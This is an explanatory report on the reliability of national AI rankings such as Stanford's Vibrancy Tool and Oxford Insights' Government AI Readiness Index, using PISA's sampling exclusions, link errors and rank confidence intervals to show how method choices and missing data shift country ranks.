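# The Reliability of National AI Capability and Talent Rankings

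## National AI rankings and the idea of a race

National AI rankings order countries by how much artificial intelligence they produce or how prepared they are to use it. Universities, consultancies, news companies and international bodies have published them since 2017, mostly once a year. Ministers, journalists and forecasters cite them as evidence of which country is ahead.

A country's position can vary widely between AI rankings. When Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI released its Global AI Vibrancy Tool in November 2024, China ranked 2nd of 36 countries, behind the United States. In the 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, which the British consultancy Oxford Insights compiles, China ranked 23rd. The Stanford tool measures AI activity across a whole country, while the Oxford index measures a government's capacity to use AI in public services, which explains much of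 the gap. Cruz (2025) reported in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* that China ranked 6th in the Oxford index a year later. In *Are we ready for AI?*, Levy Yeyati (2025) compared seven similar indexes and found that China's best and worst ranks were 31 places apart, compared with 61 for India and four for the United States.

### The race narrative

A race narrative presents AI development as a contest between countries, with a leader, a gap and a finish. Rankings supply the leader and the gap, but no index has a score at which the contest would be over.

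The public use of Stanford's ranking shows how the idea of an AI race takes hold. Stanford HAI's press release of 21 November 2024, *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking*, added that India and the United Arab Emirates completed the top five for "global AI leadership". Stanford published a new edition a year later, and on 14 December 2025 the Indian magazine Business Today used it to present India as a "powerhouse". Its article *Global AI race* (2025) reported that India ranked third with 21.59 points, behind the United States with 78.6 and China with 36.95. In January 2026, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Kristalina Georgieva, put India in a second group of AI economies at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, replied that he did not know the IMF's criteria, but that Stanford ranked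 India third in the world for AI penetration, preparedness and talent. Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung* (2026) reports the exchange.

The magazine and the minister repeated the rank more faithfully than its meaning. Stanford measures "vibrancy", which it defines as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within a country. The magazine wrote of "competitiveness", and the minister spoke of "preparedness", which is the title of the IMF's index and is not among the indicators that Stanford listed in 2024. The gaps between countries' scores were also left out. India ranked third with little more than a quarter of the American score.

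The objection most relevant to rankings comes from Holland Michel's *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (2023), published by Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs. He accepts that a company can gain by moving first but doubts that the same holds for a state. More data, money and engineers may give a country more AI than its neighbours, but he argues that this need not leave its people better off. Nor need it make the country stronger, since AI at the time still often failed at critical functions. The wish to stay ahead also encourages countries to move fast, and so to exempt ventures from regulation or advertise their rules as the lightest. Saudi Arabia's AI strategy, for example, promised the "most welcoming legislation". Holland Michel partly blames this attitude for the failure of international talks, up to 2023, to produce binding rules on autonomous weapons.

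His point about technical weakness dates from April 2023 and has aged. By 2025, AI agents scored 66.3% on OSWorld, a test of carrying out tasks on a computer, against a human baseline of 72.35%, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). A country with far more AI than its rivals more plausibly has an advantage now than it did then. The rest of his argument does not depend on the systems being poor, and more capable systems, if anything, make it more dangerous to skip a safety check to keep a place in a ranking. His evidence is largely the wording of national strategies, though, which shows that governments talk about AI as a race but shows less clearly that they legislate accordingly.

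He also objects to what a race makes people count. Start-ups, patents, graduates, public spending, ethics boards and job fairs are easy to tally. A free press, the rule of law and economic equality are rarely included, although he thinks they are better signs of whether a country can use AI for the common good. Governments that want to see their progress in the race turn to an index, and some publishers have encouraged this. In 2022 Stanford's website presented the vibrancy tool as a way to see "who is leading the global AI race". Oxford Insights conceded in a 2019 annex that indices like its own risked creating such a race, and Holland Michel notes that the warning seems to be missing from the next two editions.

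More recently, Lawrence (2026) objected in *Time to Reset*, a set of slides for a Financial Times event, that calling AI a race "implies one winner". He argues that the value of AI comes from its spread through millions of firms. In his view, a country that hosts a leading laboratory but cannot spread the technology captures almost none of that value, so ranking countries by their best model would reward the wrong thing. Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, collect essays against the idea of a zero-sum contest between two powers. The contributors worry less about whether this idea is accurate than that it could become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. These criticisms are compatible with real competition between countries, but they dispute that all countries are competing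 for the same goal, an assumption built into any index that ends in a single total.

### Four families of ranking

The rankings differ most in the data they use. A composite index combines many measured quantities, called indicators, into a single score by rescaling, weighting and adding them. Examples of indicators are AI patents and private investment. Talent counts tally researchers or workers, and paper and patent counts tally research output. Model comparisons evaluate AI systems directly, usually frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models available at the time.

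The coverage figures below for composite indexes come mainly from Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, an overview of nine measurement projects.

| Family | Ranking or data | Publisher | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index | Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | 188 in 2024, 195 in 2025 |
| Composite index | AI Preparedness Index | IMF | 174 |
| Composite index | Global Index on Responsible AI | Global Center on AI Governance | 138 |
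| Composite index | Global AI Index | Tortoise Media, a British news company | 83 |
| Composite index | AI and Democratic Values Index | Center for AI and Digital Policy | 80 |
| Composite index | Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford HAI | 36 in the 2024 release |
| Composite index | AI Governance International Evaluation Index (AGILE) | An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a partner centre | 14 at first, up to 40 in 2025 |
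| Talent count | Global AI Talent Tracker | MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago | No fixed list |
| Paper and patent count | AI publications, citations and patents | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | No fixed list |
| Model comparison | Notable machine-learning models by country | Epoch AI, a research organisation | No fixed list |
| Model comparison | Best US and Chinese models on Arena, where users vote between two models' answers | Stanford HAI | 2 |

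The number of countries ranked is a little uncertain. For the Oxford index, Levy Yeyati gives 183 countries, while Puerta Pereira gives 188 in the text and 193 in a table, probably because some of these figures come from different editions. Rankings based on counts have no fixed list, so a country appears when one of its researchers, papers or models is counted. The Arena comparison covers only two countries, with 1,503 points for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one in 2026, so it doesn't show which country is third.

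The families also draw on one another's data. For its 2024 release, Stanford took publications and patents from the Georgetown centre, notable models from Epoch AI, and figures on skills and hiring from LinkedIn. Holland Michel calculates that seven of the ten measures he attributes to the Oxford index came directly from other indexes. A flaw in a count therefore carries over into any composite that uses it, where it is harder to see. A composite can also come from a party with an interest in the result. In February 2024, Asia News Network's *AI index ranking reflects China's strength in AI governance* cited the first AGILE edition, which Chinese institutes had initiated, as evidence of China's leading role.

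### How a composite index is made

The makers of an index start with a construct, the thing they want to measure. They choose indicators for it, fill or skip gaps in the data, put the indicators on one scale, weight them and add them up. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps for Stanford's index, which had 42 indicators, from journal papers to internet speed, in eight groups called pillars.

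Papers, dollars and megabits do not add, so the next step is normalisation, the rescaling of indicators with different units to a common range. Stanford uses the min-max method:

x′ = 100 (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is a country's raw value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values among all the countries in the list. The top country gets 100 and the bottom one gets 0, however near or far apart they are. A weighted sum then combines the rescaled values into a score S:

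S = w₁x′₁ + w₂x′₂ + … + wₙx′ₙ, where the weights w add up to 1

Stanford applies weights twice, first within each pillar and then across pillars. Four senior members of the team each set the weights separately by judgement, and the tool takes the median. They thought education and responsible AI were relatively important but gave them lower weights because the data covered too few countries. The weights therefore reflect both how important the team thought a subject was and how well it has been measured.

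Suppose three countries and two indicators, AI papers per year and private investment in AI.

| Country | Papers (thousands) | Rescaled | Investment ($bn) | Rescaled | Score, weights 50/50 | Score, weights 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 26 | 32 | 66 | 79.6 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 60 | 100 | 75 | 65 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Country A's investment rescales to 100 × (26 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 32. With equal weights, B comes first, 75 to 66. If papers get 70% of the weight, A comes first, 79.6 to 65. The lead changes when papers get about 58% of the weight, and the data can't determine whether their weight should be above or below that. Stanford's website, to its credit, lets users change the weights, but newspaper headlines report the default ranking.

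Under min-max normalisation, the order of two countries can also depend on a third, even if the weights stay equal and the two countries' own data don't change. If country C had published 50,000 papers instead of 20,000, it would still be last on both indicators, but the minimum for papers would be higher. B's 60,000 papers would then rescale to 20, its total would fall to 60, and A would take first place with its old score of 66.

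Missing data can also change a ranking. If A's investment figure were unavailable, Stanford's 2024 rule would fill the gap with the median of the other countries, which rescales to 50, and A's score would rise from 66 to 75, level with B. The formula in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) instead divided each country's total by the number of indicators available for that country. Under that rule, with equal weights, A would score 100 on its papers alone.

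Oxford Insights weights its index differently, averaging indicators into dimensions, dimensions into three pillars and pillars into the score, with equal weights at each level. Individual indicators still end up with unequal weights. In the 2024 structure that Puerta Pereira describes, a national AI strategy is the only indicator in one of the government pillar's four dimensions, so it carries 1/3 × 1/4, or a twelfth, of the total. Household internet access shares its dimension with three other indicators, in a pillar of three dimensions, so it carries 1/36. Holland Michel had complained that an earlier edition counted having a strategy as much as the national rate of internet use, and by this arithmetic the 2024 edition counts it three times as much.

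### Reliability, validity and three ways to fail

A ranking is reliable if fresh data, or an equally defensible method, would give about the same answer. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Rank uncertainty is the range of positions a country could hold given sampling error, missing data and reasonable changes of method. The toy example is unreliable at the top of the list because A and B could each be first or second, while Country C is safely last.

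A measure can be reliable but not valid, or the reverse. Stanford's education pillar consisted of two indicators, both about AI study programmes taught in English. Anyone could repeat that count and get much the same result, but it shows little about how well China or Germany teaches AI in its own language. Surveys of how many firms use AI would be closer to what most readers want to know, but Stanford left them out because they covered too few countries. It also left out opinion surveys because their questions change from year to year. China's ranks of 2nd in one index and 23rd in another do not show that either index is unreliable, because the two measure different things. Readers go wrong when they treat both ranks as answers to the question of who is ahead.

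International school tests, which have ranked countries by their pupils' results for decades, have run into three problems that recur in AI rankings.

Sample exclusion occurs when a ranking omits part of the population it claims to describe, whether because of a rule, missing data or refusal. A "global" ranking of 36 countries, for example, leaves out most of the world's countries.

Construct drift occurs when what a measure captures changes between editions but its name, or the way people read it, stays the same. Stanford's tool kept its name in 2025, but its makers revised what goes into the score. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a "streamlined indicator set".

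A league-table incentive is the pressure to raise a country's rank by improving its scores on an index's indicators rather than what those indicators stand for. Levy Yeyati warns that governments may "invest for the index" by publishing glossy strategies, chasing patent counts or setting up showcase institutions.

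## PISA and the known failures of international test rankings

All three problems have long affected the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has run it since 2000. The OECD publishes the test's sampling rules and much of its data, so outsiders can check how well countries follow the rules.

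The newest PISA round took place in 2025, and the OECD released the results on 8 September 2026. According to Schleicher (2026), in *Insights and Interpretations*, more than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took part, representing about 33 million 15-year-olds. A group of four Chinese regions came first in science and mathematics, and Singapore came first in reading. Schleicher, who directs the OECD's work on education, treats 20 points on the PISA scale as roughly a year of learning.

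### How PISA draws its sample

OECD Secretary-General Cormann (2026) compared PISA to an opinion poll when he launched the results. A contractor first draws schools at random, giving larger schools a greater chance of selection. A national centre in each country then draws pupils at random from lists those schools supply. Each country needs at least 150 schools and, for the computer-based test, at least 6,300 pupils. The target population is pupils aged from 15 years and 3 months to 16 years and 2 months who are in grade 7 or above, which excludes teenagers who have left school.

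The OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025) lets a country exclude up to 5% of its target population. The country can leave out remote or tiny schools, pupils whose disabilities prevent them from taking the test, and newcomers with less than a year's teaching in the test language. At least 85% of the sampled schools and 80% of the sampled pupils must take part. If too few schools agree, the country can approach replacement schools, which are next to the missing ones on the sampling list.

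Simple arithmetic shows why the ceiling matters. If a country leaves out a share e of its pupils, the published average is too high by

bias = e × (T − X)

where T is the average of the pupils who took the test and X is the average that the missing pupils would have scored. With 5% missing and a gap of 100 points between the two groups, the bias is 5 points. The gap is a guess, since nobody tested the missing pupils, but the formula gives a sense of scale. It applies equally to pupils who refuse or stay at home, except that statisticians can partly correct for those by giving more weight to similar pupils who did take the test.

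### Who is left out

The OECD's *Important note regarding countries participating in PISA 2025* marks six countries with an asterisk for missing at least one sampling standard: Albania, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United States. In the United States, school and pupil response rates were both below the minimum, exclusions were over the limit, and only 4,625 pupils in 144 schools completed the test. The OECD estimated that, in the most extreme case, the missing schools could have shifted American results by about 15% of a standard deviation in either direction, and the missing pupils could separately have shifted them by about 16%. Each shift is worth roughly 15 points on the PISA scale. The OECD could not establish which direction was more likely. According to Chalkbeat (2026), an American education news site, only Albania's results were similarly uncertain.

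PISA does not mark every breach of its standards with an asterisk. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* (2026) reports that Spain excluded 7.9% of its pupils in 2025. Spain has no asterisk, although the OECD left it out of the average change since 2022. Scotland, which takes part within the United Kingdom, excluded 7.89%, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*.

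Schools in Catalonia excluded 591 of the 2,545 pupils selected for PISA, or 23.2%. The schools judged that 493 of these pupils had a cognitive, behavioural or emotional disability, and no one checked their decisions before the test. Catalan News' *Incident in PISA tests mean Catalan results not comparable with other territories* (2026) reported that the regional government declared the results unusable for comparison and opened proceedings to find out why so many pupils were excluded. As one would expect with so many exclusions, the results improved on 2022 in all three subjects and were above the Spanish and OECD averages, Catalan News' *PISA tests* (2026) reported. If the excluded pupils would have scored 100 points lower on average than those tested, leaving them out raised the Catalan average by about 23 points, more than a year of learning.

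Sweden excluded 11.1% of its target population from PISA 2018, up from 5.7% in 2015, and its reading score rose from 500 to 506. If the excluded pupils would have scored 100 points below the rest, the additional exclusions would explain about five of those six points. The OECD kept Sweden in the ranking. In the next round, the Netherlands excluded 8.4%, Latvia 7.9% and Sweden 7.4%, according to *PISA Report*, from the Catalan daily Ara. Half the countries in TIMSS 2023, which tests mathematics and science, also excluded more than 5% of their fourth-grade pupils, according to IEA (2025), the association that runs the tests.

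China has never entered PISA as a whole country. Shanghai took part alone in 2009 and 2012, and came first in all three subjects both times. In 2015 Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Guangdong entered together, and OECD (2016) reported a single result for them. They scored 494 in reading, about the OECD average. In 2018 Zhejiang replaced Guangdong, and the reading score rose to 555, the highest in the world. Better teaching could hardly have added 61 points in three years, so much of the rise probably came from the change of provinces and the pupils sampled in them. The OECD names the four regions in its tables, but newspapers shortened the name. The Star's *China's schoolchildren are now the smartest in the world* (2019) credited the whole country with the results of regions that hold about a seventh of its people. The same four regions entered again in 2025 and scored 37 points above Singapore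 in science.

Smaller losses can also add up, as they did in Canada in 2015. About 4% of 15-year-olds were not in school. Canada excluded 7.5% of the remainder, double the OECD average. Some 72% of the schools approached took part, and 81% of the selected pupils in them sat the test. Multiplying the shares that remained gives

0.96 × 0.925 × 0.72 × 0.81 ≈ 0.52

so the results represented about half of Canada's 15-year-olds, compared with more than 90% in Finland, Estonia, Japan and South Korea. Canada scored 527 in reading, 11 points above Japan. If the missing half would have scored about 23 points below the pupils who were tested, that lead would disappear. A gap of that size is plausible, because pupils who miss tests tend to do worse at school. Canada passed the checks at the time, as did most countries in its position. Between 2000 and 2015 the OECD required 24 analyses of whether missing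 schools had biased the results, and 21 of them ended with the country's data accepted without restriction.

John Jerrim, an education researcher at University College London, made the same case about the United Kingdom's 2018 results. Around one in six pupils selected in the UK was absent or refused to take part, according to FFT Education Datalab, a British research group, and only Portugal had a lower pupil response rate than England. Officials at the OECD and the Department for Education considered the English sample representative. Jerrim told the education magazine Tes there was "clear evidence" that some lower-achieving pupils had been "systematically excluded" in England and Wales. If the absent sixth would have scored 50 points lower than the others, the UK average was about eight points too high. An eight-point drop would move the UK from 8th to 12th in the 2025 science table. Jerrim's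 criticism led the UK's statistics regulator to urge officials to publish their bias analyses in full, Tes reported.

### When the test changes

Comparing PISA scores over time requires a consistent test, but the test changes regularly. The largest change came in 2015, when most countries moved from paper to computers. In a trial the year before, the OECD had randomly assigned pupils to one version or the other. Jerrim and colleagues analysed the trial data for Germany, Ireland and Sweden and found that pupils who used computers scored around 20 points lower, though the gap varied by country and subject. The OECD adjusted for this by linking the old and new scales through questions that were equally hard in both versions, but Jerrim and colleagues found that the adjustment removed only part of the difference. A country that switched to computers in 2015 could therefore have seemed to decline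 even if its pupils knew as much as before.

To allow for such changes, the OECD adds a "link error" to comparisons over time, an estimate of how far the scale may have shifted between rounds. The standard error of a change in a country's score is

SE(change) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + LE²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two averages and LE is the link error. For reading between 2015 and 2018, LE was about 3.9 points. With standard errors of 2.5 points in each year, the formula gives 5.3, so a change must exceed about 10 points before it stands out from the noise. Sweden's six-point rise fell well short of that even before anyone counted the exclusions.

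Subject frameworks, the documents that define what a test should cover, also change. PISA introduced new science frameworks in 2015 and 2025. The 2025 framework merged the 2015 competency for interpreting data and evidence with the design of experiments, and added a competency for finding, evaluating and using scientific information to make decisions. "Agency in the Anthropocene", roughly the ability to act in a world shaped by humans, is a central concept of the new framework, according to a glossary in Greiff, Diedrich and colleagues' contribution to the German volume *Bildung im Spannungsfeld von Innovation und Transformation*.

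The mix of competencies tested affects the order of countries. On the subscales in OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, Chinese Taipei scored 544 for explaining phenomena, third in the world, and 528 for using scientific information, tied for fifth. The United States came 12th for using scientific information and joint 18th for designing experiments. The old and new frameworks are both reasonable definitions of scientific literacy, but a country can gain or lose places because the OECD changed from one to the other.

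The OECD also changed the software in 2025 and expected the old questions to look slightly different on screen but work the same way. Average scores in member countries fell by about 14 points in reading and 9 in mathematics between 2022 and 2025, while science was stable. If the new software had lowered scores in every subject, science should have fallen too, but this is weak evidence because the science framework was also new. Six education systems, including Rwanda and Cambodia, still took the test on paper and appear in the same table.

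### How many countries can be told apart

Even a perfect sample is still a sample, so each score has a margin of error and so does each rank. Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm, three economists and a statistician, worked out how to turn the first into the second, and used PISA as one of their applications. Their method starts with the difference between a country's score and that of every other country, and puts an interval around each difference:

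(score of j − score of k) ± c × SE(j, k)

SE(j, k) is the standard error of the difference between countries j and k. The multiplier c must be large enough for all the intervals to contain the true differences together in, say, 95% of samples. For a single comparison c would be 1.96, but one country in a table of 91 has 90 comparisons, and with c at 1.96 a few of those intervals would miss the true difference by chance. The value of c comes from simulating many new samples.

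If the interval for country j's score minus country k's lies entirely below zero, k is clearly ahead of j. If it lies entirely above zero, k is clearly behind. Let A be the number of countries clearly ahead of j, B the number clearly behind, and p the number in the table. The confidence set for j's rank then runs from A + 1 to p − B. A simpler method, drawing new samples and recording how often each country takes each rank, can fail when several countries are nearly tied, which is when the uncertainty matters most.

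For each country's 2025 science score, the OECD lists the countries whose scores are not significantly different. The ranges below come from counting the countries on those lists.

| System | Science score | Published rank | Systems not clearly different | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang | 597 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Singapore | 560 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Japan | 538 | 5 | 2 | 3–5 |
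| United Kingdom | 511 | 8 | 4 | 8–12 |
| United States | 502 | 13 | 13 | 8–21 |
| France | 483 | 27 | 13 | 20–33 |
| Serbia | 429 | 54 | 12 | 48–60 |

Ranges built from one pair at a time are slightly too narrow because, unlike the economists' method, they don't adjust for the number of comparisons. Even so, only the top two systems have a rank that is certain despite sampling error. The United States has a wide range partly because its small sample makes its score imprecise. Its score is not clearly different from Belgium's, which is 12 points lower, whereas the United Kingdom is clearly ahead of Finland, which is only seven points lower. The American range also leaves out possible bias from missing schools, which in the OECD's worst case could alone put the country anywhere from 8th to about 22nd.

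Mogstad and his colleagues found that claims about which countries do best and worst in PISA are fairly reliable even after accounting for uncertainty. Ranks are least informative in the middle of the table. In 2025, sixteen education systems, from Czechia in 20th place to Luxembourg in 35th, had science scores within 16 points of each other, so one point corresponded to about one place.

Changes in rank are harder to interpret than the ranks themselves, because they also depend on who else takes part. Saudi Arabia gained 23 points in science between 2022 and 2025 but fell two places. Kosovo's score did not change, but it fell eight places. Ten of the systems above Kosovo have no 2022 figure in the OECD's comparison, so it fell mostly because more systems were ranked. New Zealand gained one point in mathematics and rose seven places because others did worse.

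### What governments do with their rank

PISA has changed policy in many countries, sometimes for good reasons. Germany's poor results in the first round, published in 2001, became known as the "PISA shock", and the country later adopted national education standards and expanded all-day schooling. According to Tes, Michael Gove, a former education secretary in England, used England's position to justify sweeping school reforms. After Danish reading scores fell by 29 points in the 2025 results, Denmark's minister spoke of a learning crisis, according to The Northern Voices' *PISA 2025*.

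Australia went further and wrote a target rank into law. The Australian Education Act of 2013 set the goal of placing among the top five countries in reading, mathematics and science by 2025. That year, Australia ranked 11th in reading and science and 17th in mathematics. As with any rank target, Australia could have met this one without improving if enough other countries had declined. Its reading score fell seven points between 2022 and 2025, yet its reading rank rose one place.

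In 2014 more than 80 academics wrote an open letter to Schleicher objecting that PISA's three-year cycle led governments to look for quick fixes to raise their rank, although lasting changes in education take decades. Schleicher replied that nothing suggested PISA had caused a shift to short-term fixes, and that it had given policymakers and researchers more chances to work together. The evidence from Germany gives him some support, because standards and longer school days are not quick fixes. The Australian target is better evidence for his critics. In a 2026 booklet he wrote that PISA's significance was "not simply about rankings" and that its findings did not prescribe particular solutions, but the booklet also lists each country's change in rank since 2022 beside its score.

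PISA is difficult to game. A contractor normally draws the school sample, the questions are secret, and pupils have no grade at stake. The easiest ways to raise a score without better teaching are to leave out weak pupils and to practise similar questions. The first is possible because schools decide which pupils to exclude. The safeguard against this failed in Catalonia, but no one has shown that schools there meant to raise the score. Practising the test's style of question might help pupils, if the questions are good. Uzbekistan gained 83 points in science in three years, which the OECD's estimate equates to more than four years of learning. PISA's tables can't show how much of that gain came from learning science and how much from familiarity with the test.

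### Where the comparison with AI rankings breaks down

PISA gives a sample of people the same test and publishes standard errors and exclusion rates. Most AI rankings do neither, so the lessons from PISA apply to them only in part.

The method for calculating confidence intervals for ranks needs a standard error for every score, which a composite index usually lacks. The index's uncertainty comes mostly from its makers' choices of method. A publisher could still recalculate the ranking under many reasonable choices and report the range of results, but that range would describe disagreement about method and would have no 95% confidence level. Paper and patent counts can cover every record in a database, so they have little sampling error, and their uncertainty comes from what the database leaves out.

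Exclusions are harder to measure in AI rankings than in PISA because the total is often unknown. The OECD can calculate that Spain left out 7.9% of its pupils because it knows roughly how many 15-year-olds are in Spanish schools. No comparable register lists the world's AI researchers or the AI systems that governments use, so a ranking can omit a large part of either and nobody can calculate what share is missing.

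The OECD also repeats old questions to link each round to the next, and publishes an estimate of the linking error. An index that changes its indicators has no comparable link between editions unless its makers recalculate earlier years with the new set. Otherwise, a country's move between two editions reflects both changes in the country and changes in the indicators.

PISA scores are averages, so Estonia can come sixth in science, ahead of countries many times its size. AI rankings often add up papers, money or models, and large countries have more of all three. Whether the total or the average matters depends on the question. Forecasting who will build the most capable models requires information about a handful of laboratories, and an average over the population would help little. Forecasting how well a country will use AI in its hospitals might require the average.

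PISA and AI indices also differ in how much control governments have over the evidence. Ministers can change a curriculum, but their pupils still have to answer PISA questions they have not seen. If an AI index gives points for a published strategy, a government can earn those points by publishing one.

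## The Government AI Readiness Index

Oxford Insights has given governments points for publishing an AI strategy since at least 2019, but little else in its Government AI Readiness Index has stayed the same. The first edition, in 2017, ranked OECD members on nine indicators, while the eighth ranks 195 countries on 69. According to the eighth edition (Iida, Rahim et al., 2025), national governments, UNESCO and the G20 use the index as a benchmark. Oxford Insights published that edition in December 2025 and replaced it in January 2026 because its scores and ranks contained errors.

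### Eight editions

Miller and Stirling (2019), in *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019*, scored 194 governments on 11 indicators. Their "exam question" was how ready each government was to use AI in delivering public services. Oxford Insights kept this question until 2024 but changed how it measured readiness. By 2022 the index had 39 indicators, grouped into ten dimensions and three pillars: Government, Technology Sector, and Data and Infrastructure. The 2024 edition had 40 indicators, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*, which examines the dataset.

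The number of countries in the index has risen and fallen. *East Asian governments surge in AI readiness* (Global Government Forum, 2022) reported that the 2021 edition ranked 160. *Government AI Readiness Index 2022* (Rogerson, Hankins et al., 2022) ranked 181, and *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel et al., 2023) ranked 193. Both included only countries with data for more than half of the indicators. The 2024 edition used the same rule and ranked 188, leaving out seven countries, including North Korea, Monaco and Palau. The 2025 edition ranks all seven.

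| Edition | Countries | Indicators | Structure | Missing figures | China's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 194 | 11 | 4 clusters | Count as nothing | 20 |
| 2022 | 181 | 39 | 3 pillars | Estimated | 17 |
| 2023 | 193 | 39 | 3 pillars | Average of similar countries | 16 |
| 2024 | 188 | 40 | 3 pillars | Average of similar countries | 23 |
| December 2025 | 195 | 69 | 6 pillars | Rule not in the report | 6 |
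| January 2026 (corrected) | 195 | 69 | 6 pillars | Rule not in the report | 8 |

Miller and Stirling did not compare their results with the 2017 edition because the scope and method had both changed. Later changes were smaller but still moved scores. In 2022 Oxford Insights added two indicators on open data and data governance, and the average score for Data Availability fell by ten points. That dimension made up a ninth of the total, so the new indicators alone lowered the average country's overall score by about 1.1 points. In 2023 the company replaced four indicators. One of them, a count of the five largest providers' cloud regions, was replaced with the number of top-500 supercomputers in a country because the team had come to think the count was unfair to other providers.

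### Filling the gaps

Miller and Stirling put each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1 and added the results with equal weights. They chose not to estimate missing figures, partly because they thought a lack of data was "itself revealing", so a country scored zero on any indicator for which it had no data. China did not appear in the Open Data Index, their source for data availability, and came 20th with 7.370 points. Because Chinese central and local governments were already using AI in public services, Miller and Stirling would have expected China "at the top, or very near to the top". They attributed its low place largely to missing data.

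The index's own scores support only part of that explanation. A perfect open-data score would have added one point, raising China's total to 8.370 and placing it 11th, between Japan (8.582) and Australia (8.126). The gap in the open-data source therefore lowered China's rank by at most nine places, and its scores on the other ten indicators kept it out of the top ten. Three of those ten indicators came from a World Economic Forum survey of executives, and two of the three dated from 2016.

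Later teams filled in missing values. Hankins and colleagues replaced a country's missing value with the average for its peer group, the countries in the same region and World Bank income group. Where a country had no usable peers, as with the United States and Canada, they left the value missing and averaged the remaining figures.

Taiwan's rank shows how much the treatment of missing data can matter. Taiwan came 41st in 2019, when the index scored missing values as zero, then 14th in 2022 and 19th in 2023. Other parts of the method changed too, but more than 40% of Taiwan's figures in 2023 were estimates, probably because many of the sources are United Nations and World Bank datasets and Taiwan belongs to neither organisation. The index filled these gaps with the average for high-income East Asian countries, which include Singapore, South Korea and Japan. That average may be a fair guess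 at Taiwan's missing values, but part of Taiwan's score was therefore based on other countries' data. Taiwan was the only top-60 country among the 26 that Hankins and colleagues listed as relying this heavily on estimates.

Estimation also hides how old the real figures are. The team found no replacement for a 2019 indicator of how well governments respond to change, so the 2023 edition still used it, and later improvements could not raise a country's score on that indicator. Some countries' figures for research spending or internet access were five or more years out of date.

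### Why size counts for little

Unlike Stanford, Hankins and colleagues normalised most indicators in the three-pillar editions with a minimum of zero instead of the lowest observed value, so a change in the bottom country's value did not affect other countries' scores. The maximum was often still the highest observed value, so the leading country's value affected every other country's score.

They also compressed the indicators on which a few countries are far ahead, such as AI "unicorns" (start-ups worth at least a billion dollars), supercomputers and research papers, by replacing each raw value x with log(1 + x) before rescaling it. If the leading country has 99 AI unicorns and another has nine, the second country would score about 9 out of 100 without the transformation. With it, the country scores 50, because log 10 is half of log 100.

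This is reasonable for a test of whether a government can buy AI tools at home, since a country does not need 99 unicorns for that. It also means that the index does not measure which country has the most AI. Other indicators are measured per person or as a share of households. Rogerson and colleagues attributed China's 17th place in 2022 partly to weak scores for household internet access and for the price of a connected device relative to income. They saw this as a digital divide that would make it harder to bring online services to everyone entitled to them. Poor rural connections lowered China's score, so its 17th place was not an estimate of its AI strength.

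### A new question in 2025

Iida and colleagues changed the question the index is meant to answer to "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" They give three reasons. First, AI can benefit people through schools, hospitals and the wider economy as well as through public services. Second, governments have to manage the harm that AI does. Third, they think governments want broad advice on how to respond to AI, and the new question suits that purpose better. This last reason is at least practical and perhaps commercial, since Oxford Insights advises many of the governments it ranks.

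All three are defensible reasons for building a new index, but Oxford Insights kept the old name, which makes this a clear case of construct drift. The 2025 edition also compares its rankings with those of the old index. Iida and colleagues write that China is 8th, "up from 23rd in 2024", that Spain rose from 31st to 13th and that Jamaica rose from 122nd to 99th. They attribute China's rise to growing evidence of its capabilities. That may explain part of the rise, but the new question and pillars would have changed the rank of even a country that had changed nothing.

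Iida and colleagues print each country's score on six pillars, but neither the weights of the pillars nor the rules for missing data. The weights can be worked out. Their text gives total scores for fourteen countries, from the United States to Fiji, that are consistent with the table of pillar scores, and a single set of weights reproduces all fourteen totals to within about a hundredth of a point:

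S = 0.10 × Policy Capacity + 0.25 × AI Infrastructure + 0.15 × Governance + 0.15 × Public Sector Adoption + 0.25 × Development and Diffusion + 0.10 × Resilience

These weights, and the recalculated ranks and scores below, are this report's own calculations and not figures from Oxford Insights.

| Pillar | What it covers | Weight | China's score | China's rank on the pillar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
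| Policy Capacity | A national AI policy, money for it, international cooperation | 10% | 92.50 | Joint 9 |
| AI Infrastructure | Computing power, technical networks, data | 25% | 78.36 | 2 |
| Governance | Principles, public-sector practice, regulatory compliance | 15% | 91.14 | 10 |
| Public Sector Adoption | Testing and scaling AI in government, online services | 15% | 49.02 | 97 |
| Development and Diffusion | The AI industry, skills, spread through the economy | 25% | 74.67 | 2 |
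| Resilience | Managing social, economic and security risks | 10% | 77.34 | 11 |

Half of the index's weight goes to the two pillars that depend most on a country's industry, computing power and skilled people. China ranks second to the United States on both.

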